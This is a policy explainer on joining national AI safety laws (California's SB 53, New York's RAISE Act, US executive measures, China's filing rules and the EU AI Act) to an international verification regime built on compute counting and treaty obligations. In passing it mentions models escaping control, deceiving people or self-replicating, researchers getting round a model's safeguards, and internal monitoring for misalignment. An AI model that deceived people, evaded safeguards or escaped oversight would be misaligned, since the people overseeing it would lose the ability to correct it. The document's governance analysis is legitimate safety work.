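# National AI Safety Rules and an International Verification Regime: How the Two Levels Could Fit Together

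## What national rules do, what international verification adds, and how they can be joined

A national AI safety framework is the set of laws, regulators, testing bodies and formal commitments that one country, or the European Union, uses to manage severe risks from advanced AI. An international verification regime is an agreement between states, plus the body and procedures that check whether each state keeps it. National frameworks exist in several forms, but as of December 2026 there is no international verification regime for AI. Governments have signed declarations of principle, and 22 leaders called for a United Nations institution in September 2026, but no AI agreement gives an inspector the right to enter a data centre in another country.

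*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that specify their checks or sanctions in detail, and one source lists up to a hundred separate policies. Nobody has put any of these proposals into practice, so the evidence on how the two levels might fit together comes from national AI law and from treaties on other subjects, such as nuclear material, where international inspectors check records that states keep.

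### The parts of each level

A national framework starts with duties on developers. A company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) may have to report large training runs, assess their risks, publish a safety plan and disclose serious incidents. A regulator receives the reports and can demand more information. A testing body, often called an AI safety institute, examines models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Companies that break the rules can face penalties ranging from fines to orders that take a model off the market. Countries differ in how much of this they have put into law and how much they leave to company promises.

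These frameworks rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds that rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to self-report, and holds that such reports do not replace outside oversight. Another limit of national frameworks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that a domestic regulator has legal authority over the companies on its territory but limited reach beyond it.

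A verification regime starts with a promise between states, for example that none will allow a training run above a certain size without telling the others. Each state then files declarations, which are formal reports of the facilities, materials or activities that the agreement covers. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on routine visits and, where the treaty allows it, in challenge inspections, which a member requests at short notice because it suspects a particular site. If something looks wrong, a set procedure provides for questions to the state, time to answer, a finding, and a decision by the member governments. Inside each state, a national authority collects the declarations, hosts the inspectors and answers to the international body. The regime examines the state, even when a company owns the building being inspected.

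International verification regimes often include an international body, but they do not need one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that under the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the two parties handled verification themselves and gave each other access.

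### What an inspector could count

An AI agreement needs an object that outsiders can find and measure. Most proposals choose computing hardware. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Laws often use it as a trigger: above so many FLOP, extra duties apply. The total for one training run is a simple product:

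training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

The H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, one chip would then perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 32,000 chips. Because data centres mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. The ratio changes with numerical precision, so a treaty that used the unit would have to specify the conversion in its text.

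Chips are easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects that sit in large buildings and draw a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that the supply chain depends on few companies, with TSMC alone making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The board also describes a reporting scheme based on access to chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would check for the notification before granting access.

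Still, a chip count gives little more than an upper limit on how much training a state could do. The same 32,000 chips could spend their 90 days training one model or answering customers' questions. The limit is also imperfect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes for planning purposes that developers can spread one training run over many small data centres, and that better algorithms may draw far more capability from the same compute. The paper also notes that the most powerful consumer graphics chips come close to specialised AI chips, so a treaty that ignored consumer chips would leave a gap.

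### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Suppose a state declares that a data centre only serves customers and trains no models. Meters at the site collect information on power use and network traffic around the clock, which is monitoring. Inspectors compare the readings with the declaration and judge whether the state has kept its word, which is verification. If they conclude that it has not, and other states cut off its supply of chips, that is enforcement. A regime can do one of these well and another badly. For example, accurate meters achieve little if no one is allowed to draw conclusions from them, and inspectors may find a violation that leads to no sanction.

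The literature uses these terms more loosely. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, and they deliberately include much of what others call monitoring or reporting. They treat enforcement as a separate thing that an agreement also needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has studied checks on military AI, ties verification to treaty obligations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board extends the term to developers' claims, including safety test results, so "AI verification" can mean auditing a company even when no treaty is involved.

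Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes: to detect breaches, to deter them, and to let a state that complies prove it. A competent national regulator can do a good deal of the detecting and deterring at home. International verification mainly adds the proof, which a national regulator can't do much to provide because a rival government has no particular reason to believe it.

### How a treaty reaches a company

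Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, an agreement in force binds the parties to it. Those parties are states and sometimes international organisations, not AI developers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI instruments, observes that most international law addresses governments and not technology companies. The chemical weapons treaty's organisation, for example, has 193 member states and a verification system with legal force, but Sofi (2026) complains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that it cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations.

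Implementing legislation closes this gap by turning the state's treaty obligation into domestic legal duties for companies and individuals. For example, if the state promises to declare large training runs, its statute obliges developers to report them. If parliament never passes the statute, the state is still bound by the treaty, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse.

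The only binding AI treaty so far leaves states a lot of room in how they apply it to private developers. The treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later the Council of Europe put the number of signatories at 21. A party may apply the convention's obligations directly to private actors or use "other appropriate measures" instead. Ukraine chose the latter, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Two parties can therefore place quite different duties on the same developer. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores countries' AI policies, counts an international framework for a country only if it binds at the national level.

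An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires proper effort, which lawyers call due diligence. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) applied this distinction to deep-seabed mining, where a state that sponsors a company must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. Its advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), found that this is an obligation of conduct. The state must adopt reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures and oversee their enforcement, but it is not liable for every breach by a contractor. The standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. The state also has direct obligations, including a duty to assist the international authority.

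One treaty can contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice read the Paris Agreement as requiring a result when states prepare, communicate and maintain national plans, and conduct when they carry them out. The court warned that the line between the two types is not always sharp and that neither is automatically the heavier burden. Obligations of conduct are also demanding. In a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court held that a state may be responsible for failing to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors.

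Neither opinion concerns AI, so they apply here only by analogy. But the drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice between an obligation of result and an obligation of conduct. If a developer hides a training run from a well-staffed regulator that enforces a sound law, the state has broken an obligation of result but probably not an obligation of conduct. Inspectors can check a result by counting chips and reading logs, but to judge diligence they must examine the regulator's powers, staff and record of acting on what it learns.

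### Four relations between the levels

Imagine a developer that plans a run of 10²⁶ operations, in a country that has a regulator and has joined an international agreement.

The two levels may operate separately. In that case, the regulator reviews the developer's safety plan under national law while an international body counts the country's chips, and neither uses the other's findings.

Under national implementation of international duties, the treaty sets an obligation and domestic law carries it out. For example, if a state has promised to declare every run above 10²⁵ operations, its statute requires the developer to report each such run to the national authority, which passes the declaration on.

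In international certification of national systems, usually called jurisdictional certification, an international body assesses whether a country's AI law and its enforcement meet a common standard. If they do, other states open their markets to the country's AI products. The body does not examine individual developers' training runs.

With substitution, the international body takes over the task. The developer may not start the run until that body approves it, and the national regulator has no say in the decision.

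National implementation and certification both count as integration when national regulators keep their tasks but perform them to international standards and under international checks. A treaty could use different relations for different tasks. For instance, the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence has a central technical body maintain the limits on AI research, development and deployment, but argues that it centralises only the few functions that must be central.

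### Whether a second level is worth having

The first argument for international verification is that harm from AI can cross borders. An attacker in one country can use a model trained under lax rules in another, and the victim's regulator has no power over the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that developers may also rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls.

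Then there is fear of the other side. A government may want strict rules and still hold back because it expects its rivals to relax theirs. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, yet each gains by cheating alone. Repetition can rescue cooperation, provided that cheating comes to light soon enough. Some invented numbers show how much depends on speed. Each state gets 3 per period if both show restraint, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races while the other holds back. Each period is worth 0.9 of the one before. If a cheat stays hidden for k periods, and both sides race ever after, honesty pays as long as

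0.9ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

This holds when a breach takes six periods to discover and fails when it takes seven, even though the states' intentions are the same in both cases. Verification shortens the time to discovery, so it can make possible an agreement that neither side would otherwise sign.

The model's weakness is that it assumes both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control, considers a leading state that expects its advantage in frontier AI to become lasting and decisive. Such a state would rather race, and faster detection gives it no reason to join. The argument for international verification therefore depends on what the leading states believe they would gain by winning the race, and better monitoring cannot settle that.

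Sceptics also make a more practical argument, that national rules can come sooner. TRT World's *The limits of global AI control* argues that governments can act at home, where legislatures can pass statutes and agencies can demand compliance, while broad and enforceable global rules are almost impossible. A domestic law needs no rival's consent, whereas states took decades to solve the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Harack and colleagues. But the advantage of national rules is smaller than it looks, since TRT World also concedes that lawmaking takes years while AI systems change within months, and that many states lack the expertise to regulate them. Starting with national rules also does not compete with international verification, because a state needs a reporting law and a competent office before it can declare anything to others.

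The harder objection is that states may refuse inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks expects the problem to be worse with AI, because improved analysis helps inspectors both catch violations and infer secrets they were not meant to learn. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that even the location or total capacity of a state's chips may be sensitive.

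Engineers hope to ease this with devices that confirm how chips have been used without revealing the content of the computation. Experts disagree about how soon such devices could work between rival states. The estimates the board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, reports that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need more research and testing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately pacing AI development outweigh the harms, but they urge the United States to speed up work on verification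 technology so that governments that distrust each other could make an agreement if they came to want one.

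## American and Chinese AI rules as the base for a shared regime

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, so an international regime that left out either country would have little to verify. Both countries already require developers to hand over information, though the rules serve domestic purposes. In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states, above all California and New York, while federal oversight is formally voluntary. China has no comprehensive AI law and relies on administrative measures that require companies to register public AI services and test them for forbidden content. An international body could use these rules only if they produce the information it needs early enough and let officials share it.

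### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. An inspector applying California's threshold would therefore need a model's whole training history, possibly from several data centres. Countries negotiating a treaty would also have to agree on a threshold, since the EU AI Act sets its own at 10²⁵.

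Every developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

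New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of California's wording. The governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and negotiated changes that became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

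| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a finding or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Registration | None | Large developers, at least every two years |
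| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Officials may pass incident reports to | The legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | "Other governmental entities" |

California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Both penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has reporting duties but faces no such fine for ignoring them. The revenue test would hardly work in a treaty, because a state laboratory that sells nothing could train the world's largest model and escape the heavier duties.

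New York's registration scheme is the American rule most like a treaty declaration. Large developers must tell the state who they are, who owns them and whom officials can contact, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the filing portal is open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

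Neither law sets up routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A foreign government that reused the data would be relying on the company's own claims, passed on by officials who had not checked them.

The states are now trying to fix this. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems. In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. Auditors must register with the state and meet rules on independence, and some can earn a government credential as an Independent Verification Organization (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For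 Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Developers still don't have to hire one. An executive order nine days later raised the possibility of stationing these organisations inside frontier companies, which would give California something like resident inspectors before any treaty has them.

SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The provision is modest, but treaty negotiators would want it because the reviewers must consider thresholds in international standards and aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

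The harder limit is on who may see the information. California's list of recipients includes no foreign or international body, so reports could reach one only through Washington. New York's wording is loose enough that lawyers could disagree about who qualifies. California also protects safety staff who report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, but the provision doesn't mention international inspectors.

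### How SB 53 accepts a federal rule in place of its own

SB 53 gives a small working example of two levels of government sharing a task. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting duty. The federal document must set a standard substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares to the office that it will follow the federal document, California treats it as compliant with the state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

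If a federal rule required reports within ten days, California could designate it as a substitute for its own rule, because ten days is stricter than the state's fifteen-day limit. A developer could then file one report instead of two. New York has a nearly identical designation clause but probably could not accept the same federal rule, because its own limit is 72 hours.

The two clauses also differ on who sees the report. A federal rule can qualify in California even if it doesn't require developers to send the state anything, which could leave California's attorney general responsible for punishing failures the state doesn't know about. New York requires developers that use the federal route to send copies to its office at the same time.

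This is a substitution clause in the drafter's sense that complying with one rule counts as complying with another. It doesn't substitute a higher-level body for the regulator, and it is closer to integration, because California decides which federal rules are good enough, keeps its power to penalise, and leaves every duty except incident reporting unchanged.

SB 53's equivalence provision could be adapted for a treaty with little redrafting. A national authority would designate a treaty body's reporting standard, developers would file once under that standard, and any breach of it would count as a breach of national law. But SB 53 lets California judge whether a federal standard is equivalent to its own, and a treaty that copied this would let each country excuse itself by finding the common standard inadequate. To prevent this, countries would have to write the standard into the treaty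 or have an international body judge national rules, which is called jurisdictional certification.

SB 53 recognises only federal documents. But if Congress passed a law to implement a treaty, and that law required incident reports to an equivalent standard, California could designate it.

### Washington's voluntary system

California has had little federal law to designate. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Representative Lori Trahan complained this year that no federal statute governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not change that. It encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to models but does not require it, and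 it expressly disclaims any licensing regime, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Access can begin up to 30 days before release, according to Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The framework is worded as voluntary, but it includes real testing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that developers will see the results only "as appropriate" and have little room to contest a decision that their model falls under the framework. An international body could learn a lot from such tests, but classified results are among the hardest kinds of evidence for a government to share, and foreign inspectors could not repeat a test without seeing its questions.

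The administration completed the detailed framework in August and kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting that month, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, joint testing with another country's AI safety institute and access for a treaty body would both need Washington's permission.

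Just Security argues that the president would have needed a new statute, or an existing one that the order does not invoke, to make the system compulsory. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the episode. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and on 12 June the department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

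The controls ended on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. A White House official called the order a last resort after hours of pleading for cooperation. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

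The order showed that the American government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, which is more enforcement power than either state law provides. But it treated foreign access as the danger, so an order in the same terms would also shut out an international inspector who was not an American citizen. And because the two sides negotiated the terms privately, another government has no rule to compare with its own. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. One shutdown is weak evidence for a licensing system, though a company that saw a rival lose its main product for nineteen days has good reason to join the framework.

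The companies' promises are public, at least. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces its four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of models for dangerous abilities and misalignment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
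- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* presents an assessment of the accord by a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does badly against that standard because it largely records what the companies "believe" they "should" do, and nothing in it legally compels them. The outside audits could still be valuable to a verifier, but as written, their findings go to the company's own board.

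### Binding rules, and which government should write them

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a binding alternative in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, including by evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

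An international limit would need the blocking power most. A country that promises to allow no run above a certain size must be able to stop one, and neither state law nor the June order lets an official halt a run because it is too large or too dangerous. The waiting period would be much harder to verify from outside. Inspectors would have to know when a model became available inside the company and what its staff used it for, which they could not learn by counting chips.

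Other proposals overlap with Amodei's. Trahan wants the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside frontier labs and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal blueprint from OpenAI and mentions a bipartisan draft bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte.

One argument for binding rules is that the accord does not change companies' commercial incentives to build more advanced AI, as the former CFIUS official observes. The Atlantic Council adds that a later administration can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. This is close to decisive for a shared regime, because a treaty partner needs American commitments that outlast a president and bind unwilling companies. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the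 June order a useful framework for such a system and faults it mainly for not being mandatory.

The administration replies that excessive rules slow innovation, a view that Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes as a cornerstone of its AI agenda. Trump at first refused to sign even the voluntary order because it might be too burdensome, according to Mowshowitz, and later praised the accord's "self-policing". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could absorb compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business. But it applies at least as strongly to an unpublished rulebook that the government discusses with leading companies. The innovation argument has also become somewhat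 weaker since June, because case-by-case interventions without clear rules have themselves created major uncertainty for the industry, according to Axios.

An executive order of 11 December 2025 seeks to discourage state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists the order's tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Officials could argue in court that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulation or violates the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. But an executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 gives way only to the extent that federal law displaces it.

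Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a single federal law should plainly displace state laws on frontier models, because developers sell the models across the country and the risks concern national security. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" to do nothing federally and tell the states to do nothing as well. The two positions are compatible, because Wiener objects to removing state law when no federal law exists, and Ball wants a federal law to replace it. California's governor has also asked for strong national rules, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

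The practical dispute is over whether the higher level should set a minimum that lower levels may exceed, or the only permitted rule. California takes both sides. It resists having its rules displaced by Washington, yet its SB 53 cancels any rule that a Californian city has adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. An AI treaty would raise the same choice between countries and an international body, with the large difference that no international body can override Congress as Congress can override California. Even when the United States accepted chemical weapons inspections by treaty, it attached conditions.

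### China's filing system

China's central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The filing rules date from 2022 and require the provider's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report. In practice, provincial CAC offices test a public chatbot's model before they accept the filing, so the procedure works much like licensing.

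The Chinese government therefore has compulsory access before release, while the US government only encourages it. Article 19 also requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and to give officials technical help. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a comparable duty. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, but regulators can also order a company to suspend its service.

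The assessment focuses on content. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks that providers should test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs to pass the assessment has strong reason to follow it.

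A treaty on catastrophic risk could not use China's pass mark for political content, but the testing procedure is more promising. China has offices that receive models, a fixed sampling method and a practice of refusing services that fail, so regulators could add tests for help with biological weapons without creating a new institution. The 2024 document already urged providers to watch for models that might deceive people, replicate themselves or be used to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, also covers loss of control, but it is guidance, not law.

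The Chinese measures have a large gap on internal use, where California is relatively strong. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company could train a very capable model, use it only among its own engineers and file nothing under these rules. A large developer in California would have to send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of such use. Article 19 of the measures also requires Chinese officials to keep state secrets and trade secrets confidential, so Beijing would need a new legal basis to pass filings to an international body.

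China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. To cover the whole life cycle, the standards would have to include training and internal use, where the present rules are weakest. The announcement leaves open whether the standards will be compulsory and whether anyone abroad could see the results.

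### What a verifier could use, and what is missing

Officials in both countries can find out which companies offer the leading public models and whom to contact. They also receive some information about how developers tested their models and some reports of what later went wrong. China's reporting duty under the measures covers illegal content, while the American duty covers deaths, sabotage and loss of control. An international body could fairly quickly turn this information into a shared register of developers and models, but it could not compare the safety results because the two systems test for different things.

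None of these rules provides the facts that a compute agreement depends on. Neither system requires advance notice of a training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the reports they require need not state the total, so an outsider can't tell whether a model took twice that or fifty times. No filing lists how many chips a developer uses or where they are, and nobody has to keep logs that an inspector could use to check what the chips were doing.

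Some of this would be easy to add. New York's AI office may consider further reporting requirements under its existing powers, and these might include compute totals. The CAC could change its filing forms without a new law. Government models would be harder to cover. The RAISE Act defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or group, SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and China's measures apply only to services for the public. A military laboratory in either country could train the world's most powerful model without filing a report under these rules, although a rival government would want to know about that project more than any other.

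## The European Union: a central AI regulator above national authorities

The 27 members of the European Union have already handed part of AI supervision to a common body. Their AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts general-purpose models under the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the Union's executive. National authorities supervise most other AI. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of practice to judge. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

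### Who supervises what

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a trained program that can perform many tasks, and a system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole authority over systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group, and over systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

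| Object | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| The same developer's chatbot | AI Office |
| Another company's recruitment tool that runs on the model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| An AI system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| An AI system exclusively for defence or national security | None, because the Act does not apply |

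National authorities still supervise some systems built by the model's own developer. These include certain systems for police, border agencies, banks and courts, where specialised supervisors already exist.

Supervision of models is substitution, because the AI Office does work that 27 national regulators would otherwise do. Supervision of most systems is closer to integration, because national authorities still do the work, but all apply the same EU law. If a national authority suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

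Member states probably found it easy to let a central regulator replace national authorities in supervising AI models because few of them had a frontier developer to supervise. If the United States and China accepted a similar arrangement, they would give up control over some of their most valuable companies.

### How a model passes through the rules

Suppose an American developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, on 32,000 H100 chips over 90 days, and wants to sell the model in Europe. The AI Act applies wherever the company is based, according to a summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the Union's workplace safety agency. The model easily counts as general-purpose, since the indicator in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is 10²³ operations plus an ability to generate language, images or video.

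The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations in total. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

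At a steady pace, this run would pass 10²⁵ operations on its ninth day. A company that has reserved 32,000 chips for 90 days knows in advance that it will exceed the threshold, so the two-week notification period starts before training begins. The American and Chinese rules don't require such early notice. The notification must also include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which will often mean a compute total. The developer calculates that total itself, and no official counts the chips.

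The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could feed directly into an international register. Rival states would find it harder to accept this discretion over which models count, and a treaty between them would probably rely more on the threshold alone.

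A treaty would, however, need something like the Act's method for changing that threshold. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Without a similar method, an international threshold could be out of date before every party had ratified a new one.

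The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate its risks, evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. California's SB 53 also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so these two risks would be natural subjects for a common reporting standard.

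The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can follow it or show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The preamble to the Omnibus says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act, though the Commission must still publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. Treaty drafters could borrow this arrangement by putting the duties in the treaty and the methods in a document that experts can revise. The arrangement works in Europe because a regulator decides whether a company's "other means" are good enough.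 A treaty without such a regulator would leave that decision to each state.

If a developer's written answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand source code, the hosting infrastructure, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must consider, among other things, their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

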